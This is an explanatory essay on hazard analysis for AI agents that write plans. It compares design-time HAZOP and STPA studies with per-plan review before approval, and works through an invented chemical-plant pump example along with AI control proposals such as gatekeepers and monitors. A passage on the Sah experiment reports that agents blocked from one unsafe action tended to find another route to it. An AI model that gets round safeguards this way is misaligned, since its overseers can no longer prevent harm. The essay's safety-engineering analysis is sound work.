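# Hazard analysis at design time and hazard analysis of each plan at run time

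## The two analyses and the plans they examine

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system can cause harm, their causes, and the measures that prevent or limit the damage. Engineers usually begin it while they are still designing the system. An AI agent that writes plans for others to carry out complicates this timing because it keeps producing new plans after deployment. In a design-time analysis, analysts work once, before deployment, and study everything the agent can do. In a per-plan analysis, they study each plan after the agent writes it and before anyone approves it. A layered approach combines the two, using the rules and limits from the design-time analysis to judge each plan.

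### Hazards, risks and plans

A hazard is a state or event that can lead to harm under some conditions. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, a manual for one method of hazard analysis, give the example of a chemical plant that releases toxic material on a day when the wind keeps it away from people. The release is still a hazard because it would reach a town in worse weather. They also distinguish hazards from their causes, such as a hydraulic leak or a distracted operator, and exclude states that the system must be in to do its job. Flight, for example, doesn't count as a hazard for an aircraft, even though an aircraft in flight can crash.

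Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, in *Hazard and Risk*, defines risk as the likelihood that a hazard harms a person exposed to it. A barrier that keeps people out of a dangerous area reduces the risk without removing the hazard. Analysts can state the probability of harm as a number between 0 and 1 or in words such as high, medium and low. The British Office for Product Safety and Standards accepts either in its *Risk Lexicon*. A team can list many of a plant's hazards from its drawings years in advance, but the risk also depends on how many people will be near a given pump on a given day, which the team can only determine later.

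A plan is an agent's proposed sequence of actions, before any of them is carried out. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies on agents built from large language models (LLMs), writes a plan as π = (a₁, …, aₙ). Each action aᵢ comes from the agent's set of tools and is paired with the state of the world just before it. How much a reviewer can learn from a plan depends on what each step records. In *NEXUS* (2026), a design for run-time safety software, each step records the tool's name and arguments, the kind of side effect, the permissions it needs and its estimated cost, with separate flags for irreversible and sensitive steps.

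The action space is the set of all actions the agent can take. Even a short list of action types allows a huge number of plans. With 40 types, there are about 164 billion possible seven-step sequences, without counting the choice of valve or tank at each step. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, argues that the possible failures of LLM agents are open-ended and that nobody can enumerate them at design time. That seems right about failures but less clearly right about action types, since the designers chose those. Design-time analysis depends on being able to list the action types even if the failures can't be listed. If the agent can run arbitrary code, its possible actions are open-ended too, and a list of action types is of little use to an analyst.

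A plan template is a standard sequence of actions with blanks to fill in for each use. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a planning system for LLM agents built around reusable templates called sub-plans. When a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a booking and refund the fare, the planner joins existing sub-plans for cancellation and refund, and writes only the part that connects them. Analysts can study a template once and rely on the result whenever the agent uses that template.

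For an agent that plans, design time ends at deployment and run time is everything after. Per-plan analysis takes place during run time, in the short interval after the agent has finished a plan and before it starts to execute it, so the plan itself is still at design time. Dantas and colleagues call verification in this interval "pre-execution". It can stop a plan before any irreversible effect, but it needs the complete plan. They use "runtime verification" for checks made action by action during execution, which cannot cover steps the agent has not yet generated, and "post-hoc verification" for analysis of the record afterwards, which is too late to prevent harm. Of their 38 studies, 15 work before execution, 8 during it and 6 after it; the other 9 have no fixed moment. Most of the 15 require a finite workflow that someone specified in advance, so they are closer to studying templates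 than to judging the plans an agent generates.

### Proposing, evaluating and executing

Per-plan analysis requires planning and acting to be separate, because an agent that planned and acted in a single opaque process would leave an evaluator no plan to examine. In the arrangement that separates them, one component proposes plans, often several for the same task. Other components evaluate and compare the plans and send some back for revision, and a person or an automatic gate approves one. Task-bound agents then carry out the approved plan in small steps while monitors watch the results.

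In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler proposed this arrangement as an alternative to the single powerful agent discussed in much AI safety writing. Drexler wants diverse, independent evaluators, and plan descriptions that exist outside the planner and that others can interpret. A poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection, but Drexler doesn't specify how an evaluator should find the dangers in a well-explained one. In the comments, one reader objected that such an agency looked slow, and another replied that automated evaluators could keep up in real time with perhaps 10 to 20 times the computing hardware.

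David Dalrymple's version, which he published as davidad in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* in December 2022, instead has the evaluator check a policy before it is deployed. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in whatever situation comes up, so the check has to cover plans that nobody has written yet. The architecture separates modelling the world, planning against the model, and acting. The evaluator must prove a bound on the policy's behaviour, relative to a world model that people can understand and a formal statement of what counts as unsafe. Stakeholders then review the policy and decide whether it is ready to deploy.

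Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a programme at the British research funding agency ARIA, developed this into a "gatekeeper" with a condition for deployment of roughly this form:

for every C in I, P(unsafe trajectory | C) ≤ p

Here I is the family of all plausible starting conditions for the system. One sample specification allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. Dalrymple kept run-time verification as an option and a complement. In one design, a verifier must certify before every action that a backup controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If the certificate fails or does not arrive in time, the backup takes over.

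Although the two proposals have nearly the same name, their main evaluations therefore happen at different times. Drexler's evaluators judge plans after deployment, while Dalrymple's proposal evaluates the policy that will produce the actions before it is deployed. The Safeguarded AI programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities without a dedicated team. In the 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann thought timely international consensus on a gatekeeper less likely than before and turned the programme towards verification tools and, first of all, cybersecurity. Ammann chose the tools because people's ability to verify AI-written software has not kept pace with its volume.

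### One plan under both approaches

In an invented example, an agent writes maintenance plans for the pumps at a chemical plant. It has 40 action types, including isolate, drain, remove a relief valve and restart, and it produces 2,000 plans a day, or about one every 43 seconds. A relief valve keeps pipes and casings from bursting by opening when the pressure gets too high. Pump 17 has a worn seal, and the agent's plan for replacing it has seven steps: isolate the pump, drain it, remove its relief valve for testing, replace the seal, refit the relief valve, open the isolation valves, and restart the pump.

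Under design-time analysis alone, nobody examines this plan. Months before the agent goes live, a team of engineers and operators uses the plant drawings, the list of 40 action types and the records of past accidents to work out when each action type would be dangerous. For "restart", someone points out that a pump running without its relief valve can burst a pipe, so the team writes a rule that forbids restarting a pump while its relief valve is off. The team can also make changes that nobody will be able to make later. It can take "remove a relief valve" off the agent's list and leave that job to people, or it can add a second valve to each pump so that one always stays in place. But it does not know which pump will need work on a particular day, what will be in the pipes then or what else will be going on nearby.

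Under per-plan analysis, a human or machine reviewer receives the seven steps just after the agent has written them, together with the current state of the plant. Suppose pump 18 is running and depends on pump 17's relief valve because of a temporary connection that fitters made last week. By step three at the latest, the plan would leave pump 18 running without protection. A reviewer who has the record of that connection, and who thinks to ask what else depends on the valve, can reject the plan, postpone the valve test or add a step that stops pump 18 first. The reviewer cannot redesign the pipework or control which plans the agent is able to propose in future. If the fitters never logged the connection, the reviewer will be as unaware of it as the design team was.

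### Analysis and check

The rule about restarting would not have caught the trouble with pump 18. The plan refits the valve at step five and restarts pump 17 at step seven, as the rule requires, and it never restarts pump 18. Software that correctly compared the plan with the rule would therefore pass it. Such a check gives a yes or no answer about a known rule, whereas a hazard analysis starts from the plan and the plant and looks for dangers that nobody has written down.

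Leveson and Thomas describe inverting a hazard to get a constraint that can be checked. "Aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes the constraint that aircraft must keep the minimum separation, and a further constraint covers what must happen if they violate it anyway. The pump rule was derived in the same way. Once analysts have found a hazard, software can check every plan against the resulting constraint, provided that someone has written it in a form the software can test.

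Much of what developers offer as run-time safety for LLM agents is checking. Dantas and colleagues define verification as deciding whether a plan π satisfies a property φ, written π ⊨ φ, so somebody has to supply φ beforehand. In Soteria, this happens once for each domain. An LLM drafts formal rules from an organisation's policy documents, and people validate the draft clause by clause. An automated verifier then checks that every new plan meets the preconditions of each tool it calls, cannot get stuck halfway, and cannot break a policy rule in any possible run. He and colleagues show a plan that cancels an airline booking after confirming only that the customer made it within the past 24 hours. The policy also requires the agent to confirm that no flight on the booking has already taken place, so the verifier rejects the plan before any tool runs.

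A monitor also tests each tool call during execution. With both in place, agents on four different models broke none of the rules across 207 tasks, while the rival methods reached at most 93% conformance. This is strong evidence about rule-following, but conformance rates don't measure how many dangers the policy's writers overlooked.

Checks have problems even when the danger is known. On one benchmark in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, only 24.8% to 34.2% of LLMs' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Blocking an unsafe action also doesn't provide a safe alternative. In an experiment by Sah and colleagues that the survey covers, a safeguard stopped 94% of the agents' unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed under 5% of their tasks correctly and without a violation. When the safeguard blocked one unsafe route, the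 agents tended to find another. A hazard analysis of pump 17's plan would include looking for a remedy, such as stopping pump 18 first.

A review is an analysis, rather than a check, if it could find a danger that nobody had already listed. The two can be hard to tell apart. An LLM told to look for anything dangerous in a plan is attempting an analysis, though perhaps a poor one, while a human reviewer who ticks through a form may only be doing a check.

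### Measures for the comparison

Cost is the money, labour and computing that an approach uses over the agent's whole service life. Most of the cost of design-time analysis comes before the first plan, while per-plan analysis adds to its cost with each plan. Latency is the delay between a finished plan and a decision on it. Adding reviewers does not necessarily shorten it. A hundred reviewers working in parallel might clear 2,000 plans a day, but pump 17 still has to wait for its own review to finish.

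Depth is how far an analysis follows the consequences of an action. A shallow analysis considers only the single step, while a deeper one also considers combinations of steps or other equipment, which is necessary to find the problem with pump 18. Coverage is the share of dangerous plans that an approach catches. A miss is a dangerous plan that it lets through, and a false alarm is a safe plan that it stops. Coverage means little without a count of false alarms, since a reviewer who rejected every plan would have perfect coverage but would also block necessary repairs. A deep analysis can still miss dangerous plans. For example, a reviewer may examine one plan thoroughly but never see another plan, approved an hour earlier, that makes the first one dangerous.

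The period of validity is how long people can rely on a result. A design-time study holds until the plant, the agent or its tools change significantly, which may take years. The approval of pump 17's plan may be out of date by the afternoon if it depended on pump 18 being idle and somebody has since switched pump 18 on.

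## The case for analysing the whole action space once, before deployment

Once deployed, the pump-maintenance agent writes a new plan about every 43 seconds, but a team that studies it months earlier has time to inspect the pipework, ask a fitter about the last accident and spend an afternoon discussing one valve. If the valve is a problem, the team can still have a second one installed. The team records its reasoning in a report that a regulator can read, and the owner pays for the analysis once, however many plans the agent writes.

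All of this depends on methods that can find hazards in advance. Chemical engineers have long used the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). Haugen and Rausand trace its origins to the chemical company ICI in 1963 in *Risk Assessment 9. HAZOP*. Leveson and Thomas's handbook teaches a newer method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Both methods can be tried on the pumps.

### HAZOP on the pumps

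A HAZOP team assumes that a plant works well while it runs as its designers intended, and looks for ways it could depart from that. The steps below follow *Chemical Process Hazards Analysis* (2004), a US Department of Energy (DOE) handbook reaffirmed in 2022. The team first divides the plant into nodes, which can be pipes, vessels or operating steps. The team may overlook deviations if the nodes are large, but small nodes make the work tedious and can put a cause and its consequence in different nodes. Novice leaders tend to choose too many nodes, but according to DOE (2004), such a study is less likely to miss something than one with too few.

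For each node, someone describes the design intent, meaning what should happen there. The team then combines guide words with parameters such as flow, pressure or time to form deviations. For example, "no" and "flow" give "no flow". For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and which safeguards exist, and recommends a change if the safeguards seem inadequate. In one of DOE's examples, an operator's error blocks a pump, the pressure rises and a line ruptures. The safeguard is a relief valve on the pump's discharge line. The team has to describe the consequence as if that valve had failed, so that the analysis shows how serious the danger is without it.

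For an agent, the natural node is an action type. DOE lists seven guide words: "none of", "more of", "less of", "part of", "as well as", "reverse" and "other than". Applied to a sequence of steps, "none of" can mean a skipped step, "more of" a step that goes on too long, and "reverse" two steps in the wrong order. Forty action types with seven guide words give 280 deviations. Some mean very little ("part of" a restart), while others split into several. Haugen and Rausand also list extra guide words, such as "early", "late", "before" and "after". A team can still review 280 deviations, but could never review all 164 billion seven-step sequences that forty action types allow.

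Three of the 280 rows might look like this:

| Action and guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a relief valve, "as well as" | Other equipment loses its protection too | A pipe connection lets two pumps share one valve | The other pump keeps running and may burst its casing | None, if the drawings omit the connection | Fit a second valve to each pump; log every temporary connection |
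| Drain, "less of" | Liquid stays in the casing | Blocked drain line | Liquid sprays the fitter who opens the pump | Level gauge | Have the fitter confirm at the drain that the pump is empty |
| Restart, "reverse" | The pump restarts before the relief valve is back | The agent puts the steps in the wrong order | A blocked outlet bursts a pipe | None | Forbid restarts while the valve is off; add a switch that cuts the power |

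The row about removing a relief valve covers the trouble with pump 18, months before the fitters make their temporary connection. The team can write it without knowing about pump 18, because the guide word "as well as" prompts them to ask what else might lose its protection when a valve comes off. A real team might still miss it, as HAZOP teams do miss things. They would have to think of shared valves while working through 280 deviations, without the hindsight that makes the row easy to write here.

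DOE wants people from design, engineering, operations and maintenance to take part, and credits the method's creativity to the exchanges between them. An engineer may know from the drawings that each pump has its own valve, while a fitter knows that people run temporary hoses between pumps when they're in a hurry. The team needs both facts to write the row about shared valves. Bridges and Massello (2024), in *Optimizing PHA-HAZOP while maximizing brainstorming*, draw on more than 8,000 hazard reviews by their consultancy and its associates. They halt a meeting if the unit's senior operator or process engineer has to leave.

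### STPA on the pumps

STPA starts from losses, which Leveson and Thomas define as anything unacceptable to the people with a stake in the system, such as an injury. The analysts then list the hazards that could lead to a loss under worst-case conditions, usually no more than seven to ten. For the pumps, one hazard (H-1) could be that equipment runs without a working relief valve, and another (H-2) that people open equipment that still holds dangerous liquid.

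The next step is a diagram of the control structure, which shows who commands whom and what information comes back. The agent sends orders to fitters and to motorised valves, the fitters work on the pumps, and the agent gets information back from sensors and a work log. Leveson and Thomas treat human controllers the same way as software.

The analysts then ask how each control action could be unsafe. There are four possibilities, and Leveson and Thomas state that the list is provably complete:

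- the controller fails to provide the action;
- the controller provides it when it shouldn't;
- the action comes too early, too late or out of order;
- the action stops too soon or lasts too long.

Forty action types give 160 cells, including these twelve:

| Action | Not provided | Provided | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a relief valve | The agent leaves a valve in place when its test is overdue and it may have stuck shut (H-1) | The agent orders removal while running equipment relies on the valve (H-1) | The agent orders removal before the pump is isolated and drained (H-2) | Not applicable |
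| Refit a relief valve | The plan ends with the valve still off (H-1) | The agent orders a valve back that has failed its test (H-1) | The agent orders the valve back only after the restart (H-1) | Not applicable |
| Drain | A fitter opens a full pump (H-2) | The agent drains one pump into another that a fitter has open (H-2) | Draining comes before isolation, so the pump refills (H-2) | Draining stops with liquid still inside (H-2) |

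The last column applies only to actions with a duration. The danger of a relief valve staying off for too long appears under "refit", as an order that comes too late. A cell can hold several entries. If an action has a setting, such as a flow rate, the analysts consider values that are too high, too low or in the wrong direction.

Every entry has to include the context that makes the action unsafe. Leveson and Thomas point out that engineers would never include an action in a system if it were unsafe in every context. The entry about running equipment therefore covers the removal of relief valves only in a particular state of the plant.

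Finally, the analysts work backwards from each unsafe action to causal scenarios that explain it. In the handbook's aircraft example, an automatic brake controller doesn't brake on landing because the wheel-speed signal briefly drops to zero during anti-skid operation, and the controller registers the aircraft as stopped. In a similar scenario for the pumps, the agent orders a valve removed because its records show nothing else on the line, but the fitters wrote the temporary connection in a paper log and nobody copied it into the system. Analysts must also consider correct orders that are carried out wrongly, as when a fitter takes the valve off pump 16 by mistake.

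To address this scenario, the team can require fitters to enter a temporary connection in the electronic log before they open it, which a rule about valves would not do. Design-time analysis can thus determine what information later reviewers of a plan will have.

HAZOP and STPA tend to miss different hazards. HAZOP compares events with the design intent, so the team may not question the intent itself, and removing pump 17's valve at step three is part of the agent's intended plan. Leveson and Thomas do not assume that the specified functions are safe. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) includes flawed assumptions and interactions between systems among the causes STPA can reveal, and the shared valve involves both. But a control diagram does not usually show purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are. A shared pipe is therefore easy to leave off the diagram, whereas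 a HAZOP team works from the piping drawings.

The proof that the four types are complete does not cover the scenarios, so an analyst can fill in all 160 cells and still fail to think of the paper log. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly so that reviewers can look for gaps.

### Changing the design and showing the work

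Once the team has found the shared-valve problem, it can still choose the strongest remedy, a second relief valve on every pump. Unlike a rule or a better log, the extra valve removes the danger without anyone having to remember or check anything at run time.

Haugen and Rausand note that a HAZOP should come early enough to influence the design, yet the team needs a fairly complete design to study. The usual compromise is a final check once the detailed design is ready, before construction. Leveson and Thomas prefer to apply STPA before anyone has added safeguards. The conflict between analysing early and having a complete design is less severe for an AI agent, because its list of actions is software and a team can delete an action a week before launch, whereas moving pipes in an existing plant is expensive.

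A design-time study also gives outsiders something to inspect. Under the New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), the chair should be independent of the plant's operator. Where the study is a condition of planning consent, the developer typically has to submit the chair's name for approval. The report should explain each change, name the person responsible for it, and let the authority judge whether the team was competent. STPA also links each unsafe action to a hazard and each hazard to a loss, so an inspector can trace a rule in the agent's software to the injury it should prevent. An outsider can read 280 rows and notice that one is missing, which would be much harder with 2,000 separate approvals a day.

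### How long the studies take

DOE gives time estimates for a HAZOP and for the lighter what-if/checklist method, in which a team brainstorms possible accidents and then uses a checklist to find any it missed. The estimates come from 1992 guidelines by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body.

| Study | Preparation | Evaluation | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP, small system | 8–12 hours | 1–3 days | 2–6 days |
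| HAZOP, large process | 2–4 days | 1–4 weeks | 2–6 weeks |
| What-if/checklist, small system | 6–12 hours | 6–12 hours | 4–8 hours |
| What-if/checklist, large process | 1–3 days | 4–7 days | 1–3 weeks |

In a HAZOP, the whole team is needed only for the evaluation. The leader and a scribe do most of the preparation and all of the documentation. A typical team has about five to eight people, according to the New South Wales guidelines, so the evaluation meetings for a large process take 5 to 32 person-weeks. If preparation, evaluation and documentation follow one another, the study lasts three and a half to eleven weeks. DOE names this length as the method's main limitation.

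Newer estimates vary widely. Bridges and Massello say that a well-led team can usually cover 15 to 20 deviations an hour. At that speed, the agent's 280 deviations would take 14 to 19 hours, or three to five days of meetings at the four or five hours a day they recommend. *Rules of Thumb for HAZOP Study Time Estimation*, a practitioner's blog post from The Petro Solutions, allows a whole day for one or two steps of a procedure. At that rate, forty action types would take 20 to 40 working days. The two sources may count steps differently, which could explain some of the gap, and Bridges and Massello's firm sells training in its faster methods. An owner planning a study of the pump agent should probably budget for weeks, though it may take only days.

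Formal models don't remove the uncertainty about how long a HAZOP study will take. Khan and Abbasi (1997), in *Mathematical-Model for HAZOP Study Time-Estimation*, checked their model against past studies and reported an accuracy of about 90 to 95%, compared with 85 to 90% for an earlier model by Freeman and colleagues. The Petro Solutions warns that such estimates depend heavily on how complex the leader judges the drawings to be. The estimate is about 20 hours for twenty simple drawings and about 160 for twenty complex ones, so misjudging their complexity at the start can cause an error much larger than the model's own.

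Bridges and Massello also compare two ways of studying a continuous process with 100 nodes. The usual study, with a leader and four team members, takes 1,070 staff-hours and finds 400 accident scenarios. With a dedicated scribe and their other rules, the hours they list add up to 480 (they print the total as 440), and the team finds 500 scenarios. These are estimates from the consultants' experience, not results from a controlled trial. If they are roughly right, a study can be thorough without long meetings. Tired teams stop having ideas, and a team that watches the scribe type on a screen starts editing the notes instead of looking for accidents.

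Even the slower version takes little staff time per plan. At 2,000 plans a day, the agent writes 730,000 in its first year, so 1,070 staff-hours come to about five seconds per plan.

### Templates

Studying action types one at a time can miss dangers that arise from combinations. It may be safe to remove a relief valve or to start the pump next door, but not to do both at once. Templates let a team study whole sequences of actions while keeping the number to check finite.

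Process plants do a version of this when they analyse written operating procedures, a method Haugen and Rausand call procedure HAZOP. *Guidelines for Hazard Evaluation Procedures* (CCPS, 2008) explains it step by step. According to *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* (2026), about 20% of the largest chemical, petrochemical and refining companies have taken steps to standardise such work. Many others skip it. Bridges and Massello attribute this to teams spending too long on normal operation, although they also report that 80% of catastrophic accidents happen during start-up, shutdown, maintenance and other non-routine work. An agent that writes maintenance plans is planning the kind of work that teams often neglect to analyse.

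Suppose that 200 templates, averaging seven steps each, cover everything the pump agent needs to do. One of them is "replace a seal", with blanks for the pump, the liquid and the draining time. Applying seven guide words to each step would give 9,800 deviations. For procedures, Bridges and Massello prefer open what-if questions or just two guide words. Two guide words would give 2,800 deviations, which would take roughly 140 to 190 hours of meetings at their pace. The number of possible plans, however, is unlimited, because the draining time alone can take endless values.

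Write T(x) for a template with its blanks filled by the values x. The team is trying to establish a conclusion of this form:

for every x in D and every s in A, carrying out T(x) from s leads to no hazard

One argument can cover infinitely many plans if it holds for every permitted setting in every plant state that the team assumed. Analysts often check the extremes, much as Leveson and Thomas consider settings that are too high or too low. Checking the extremes works when the danger only rises or only falls as the setting increases. It fails for a pump that shakes loose at one intermediate speed but runs smoothly above and below it.

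For the conclusion to carry over to a plan the agent writes on a Tuesday afternoon, several things must be true:

- The plan contains the template's steps in the template's order, with nothing added.
- The values in the blanks belong to D. A draining time of two minutes is no good if the team assumed at least ten.
- The plant is in a state that belongs to A when the work starts, and stays in one until it ends. For the seal template, A would exclude any state in which running equipment shares the relief valve.
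- No other plan interferes, and the agent's tools still behave as they did when the team studied them.
- If the agent joins templates together, each one ends in a state from which the next can safely start.

Planners like the one in Soteria join reusable sub-plans with steps they write themselves, which an analysis done before deployment will not have covered. The designers can restrict these connecting steps to a few approved types and analyse those too, or accept that part of each plan falls outside the analysis.

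Software can easily compare the steps and values with the template, but checking the state of the plant is harder. A team can write "no running equipment shares this valve" into the template years ahead, but someone still has to check whether it is true of pump 17 today.

### Do worst-case assumptions forbid too much?

A rule that has to be safe in the plant's worst conditions may be needlessly strict the rest of the time. Suppose that 60 of the agent's 2,000 daily plans remove a relief valve, and in one of them another pump depends on that valve. A team that bans every such removal will stop all 60 plans, and 59 of those stops will be false alarms.

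Engineers working on automated driving have had this argument about ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Analysts using the standard combine each hazard with the driving situations in which it could occur. They rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well the people involved could avoid an accident. The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. The analysts then write safety goals that the vehicle must meet.

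*The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) argues that this method suits automated driving badly. In one of its examples, a fault prevents a car from braking harder than 4 m/s². This is a hazard with a human driver, who expects the car to stop faster if someone steps into the road. An automated system can adjust for a known fault by slowing down and leaving more room. If it is also designed to avoid braking harder than 3 m/s² for comfort, it will rarely need more than 4 m/s² anyway. A fixed minimum for braking could rule out a car that would drive safely.

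They also complain that the list of driving situations is virtually endless, so nobody can show that it is complete. The standard's method takes the frequency of each situation as given, although an automated car's own decisions affect which situations it encounters. The frequency of snow or jaywalking also varies with place and season, so using one figure everywhere can make the design too conservative. All of these complaints apply to the pump agent to some degree, especially the one about frequencies, because a plant may have temporary connections everywhere during an overhaul and none for the rest of the year.

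Warg and colleagues don't conclude that designers should give up on analysis before deployment. They would have designers fix tolerable outcomes in advance and leave the car free to choose how to achieve them. Designers set a maximum frequency F for each class of consequence, from a frightened pedestrian to a death, and sort all possible incidents into types. The design is acceptable if

Σₖ f(j, k) < F(j) for every class j

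where f(j, k) is how often incidents of type k lead to consequence j. In an illustration with made-up figures, 70% of collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist at under 10 km/h cause light injuries and 30% moderate ones. The sorting can be complete by definition, since designers can make sure that every conceivable incident belongs to some type.

This approach permits more, but a yearly budget for injuries doesn't determine whether a particular manoeuvre, or plan for pump 17, is acceptable now. Warg and colleagues accept that the finished system needs to take account of risk as it drives, so they have moved part of the work to run time. Their method also requires a company to write down how many people its cars may kill or injure, which they concede may seem controversial.

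Another response is to keep the standard's method and change the vehicle. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) analyses a driverless truck that protects roadworks on the hard shoulder of German motorways. At first, the goal of keeping the truck from crossing the shoulder's markings received a high ASIL, which applied to the truck's sensors, control software and steering. The team then limited the steering angle, so that a faulty truck would drift into traffic more slowly and other drivers would have more time to react. The goal of staying behind the markings dropped to ASIL B. ASIL D, the strictest rating, now applied to the steering limit, which is probably much easier to guarantee than the recognition of lane markings.

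However, the truck does very little. It travels at 10 km/h, with a tolerance of 2 km/h, and the project dropped a plan to let it use the motorway's right-hand lane to get round obstacles because that was too challenging for the resources available. Even so, the experts needed several rounds to agree on the analysis, and Stolte and colleagues expect broader systems to need better methods and tools. Warg and colleagues doubt that this iterative approach will scale. The objection about narrowness is therefore strongest against agents with open-ended jobs and weaker against an agent that maintains pumps, because its designers can confine it without making it useless.

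A worst-case analysis can restrict an action in specific contexts rather than ban it outright. Leveson and Thomas treat STPA as a worst-case method and list an unsafe action even if a safeguard might prevent the harm. But each entry names the context in which the action is unsafe, so the resulting rule can apply only in that context. The aircraft's brake controller must not brake during a normal take-off, but it may brake on landing. A rule against removing a relief valve while equipment that is running relies on it would stop one of the day's 60 plans and allow the other 59, provided the plant accurately records which equipment shares a valve. If the team doubts that fitters will keep such a record, it can have a second valve fitted to every pump, and then all 60 plans can go ahead.

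## The case for analysing each plan just before approval

A rule that protects shared relief valves works only if somebody finds out, on the day, which pumps are running and which valves they share. Supporters of per-plan analysis would move most of the effort to that point, when the reviewer has only one plan to examine and can look up the plant's current state.

### Fewer states and more facts

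To approve a template, the design team has to show that no permitted setting leads to a hazard from any plant state it assumed. The reviewer of a single plan has much less to show:

for every s in B, carrying out this plan from s leads to no hazard

Just before approval, B contains only the plant states that fit what the reviewer knows. Suppose twenty yes-or-no facts, such as whether pump 18 is running, matter for work on a group of pumps. They can combine in 2²⁰ ways, a little over a million, and a design team must either cover them all or forbid work in those it doesn't cover. A reviewer who can observe 17 of the facts has eight combinations left to cover.

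John Rushby made an early version of this argument in *Just-in-Time Certification* (2007). He treats HAZOP and similar methods as rough ways of exploring every state a system could reach. There are far too many to examine individually, so analysts group similar states and follow only some of the paths between them. Software that works out a safe course of action at run time needs to consider only the states it can reach from the present one, and perhaps only those a short way ahead. Rushby therefore thought run-time methods "could be more credible than their design-time ancestors".

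The reviewer also has facts that nobody had earlier. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, argue that engineers could resolve many of the unknowns from development once a system is operating. One of their examples is a hay baler that controls the speed and steering of the tractor pulling it. The baler's designers can't know which tractor a farmer will use or how reliable its controls are, but they can write a certificate with conditions that the machines can check when the farmer couples them. The temporary connection between pumps 17 and 18 is a similar unknown, since it did not exist until last week.

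### Which parts of a safety case can move

Rushby starts from software that configures itself on installation. The configuration data for an aircraft's shared computers can run to 50,000 lines, and a mistake in it can disrupt many functions at once. The configuring program is hard to test because it can produce so many configurations, although each aircraft may only ever use one. Rushby suggests checking that one configuration against the requirements just before the aircraft starts to use it. The pump agent produces plans much as the configuring program produces configurations.

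Only automated calculations can move to run time in this way. Rushby calls this obvious and doesn't argue for it, but one reason is that committees don't follow a procedure that software could repeat for every plan when they decide that a risk is tolerable or that the evidence for a claim is good enough. A committee can make the decision once, in advance, and let software calculate whether each plan complies with that decision.

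The calculations need models of the system's components, and Rushby wants engineers to analyse these models, or the methods that produce them, at design time. They have to show that:

- each component's model matches how the component really behaves;
- what one component's designers assume about another agrees with the other's model;
- the components, behaving as modelled, together meet the safety requirements.

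The models must include physical equipment as well as software. If a jet engine delivers more than idle thrust while the doors of its thrust reverser are unlatched, the thrust can blow the doors off. An analyst who studied only the messages between the engine and reverser controllers would miss this hazard. Similarly, a control diagram can leave out a pipe that two pumps share.

Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, does not propose to replace analysis before deployment. Rushby thinks it already works well enough that accidents seldom happen in conditions the designers anticipated, and wants run-time methods mainly for the rest. In this version, a safety case contains statements of the form

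A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

which means that the requirement R follows from the design S and the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ. Once engineers have written the assumptions down, software can watch some of them during operation.

Rushby also warns against monitoring the wrong things. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the fuel pumps produced correct commands but could not send them, and the backup never took over. The fault lay in the requirements, so software that compared the computers with their detailed requirements would have found nothing wrong. Rushby would instead monitor a condition more closely tied to the danger, such as whether the fuel pumps activate at least once an hour. A reviewer of plans should likewise check a plan's effects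 on the plant, since every step of a dangerous plan may meet its own specification.

### The argument from automated vehicles

Safety engineers working on vehicles have reached a similar position. *Dynamic Behavior Risk Assessment for Autonomous Systems* (Feth, 2020) defines autonomous systems as systems that can behave adequately in situations nobody thought of, and concludes that engineers cannot analyse such a system's full behaviour during development. *Towards safety-awareness and dynamic safety management* (Trapp, Weiß and Schneider, 2018) adds that AI components and cooperation between systems bring uncertainties that established safety methods handle badly.

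Feth's conclusion follows almost directly from the definition, so whether it applies to a system depends largely on how well the system fits that definition. A car in city traffic clearly fits. The pump agent fits less well because its designers chose its forty action types, although fitters can still use hoses to put the plant into states that aren't shown in any drawing.

Another argument is cost. *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems* (Weiss and Trapp, 2019) claims that static methods would force designers into such strict worst-case assumptions that they could not develop autonomous systems at a reasonable cost. According to *Introducing ASIL inspired dynamic tactical safety decision framework for automated vehicles* (Khastgir, Sivencrona and colleagues, 2017), analysts who define hazards broadly are tempted to pick worst-case events, which lead to high ASILs and so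 to more design and verification work. The vehicle may also perform worse. In Fraunhofer's *On the road with autonomous vehicles*, the researcher Rasmus Adler complains that worst-case calculations make vehicles slower. Schneider and colleagues give the example of formal driving rules whose safe distances designers fix in advance. Human drivers break these rules quite often, so a car that always obeys them can be overly cautious without necessarily being safer.

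Khastgir and colleagues propose calculating the ASIL from the situation at each moment. Because experts disagree about such ratings, and the same expert may rate a situation differently on another day, the proposal first turns the ratings into rules. In one example, the severity of hitting a pedestrian moving at 2 to 6 km/h is S1 if the car is travelling below 11 km/h, S2 from 11 to 16 km/h, and S3 above that. A car can lower the rating by slowing down, and so stay in service where it might otherwise have to stop.

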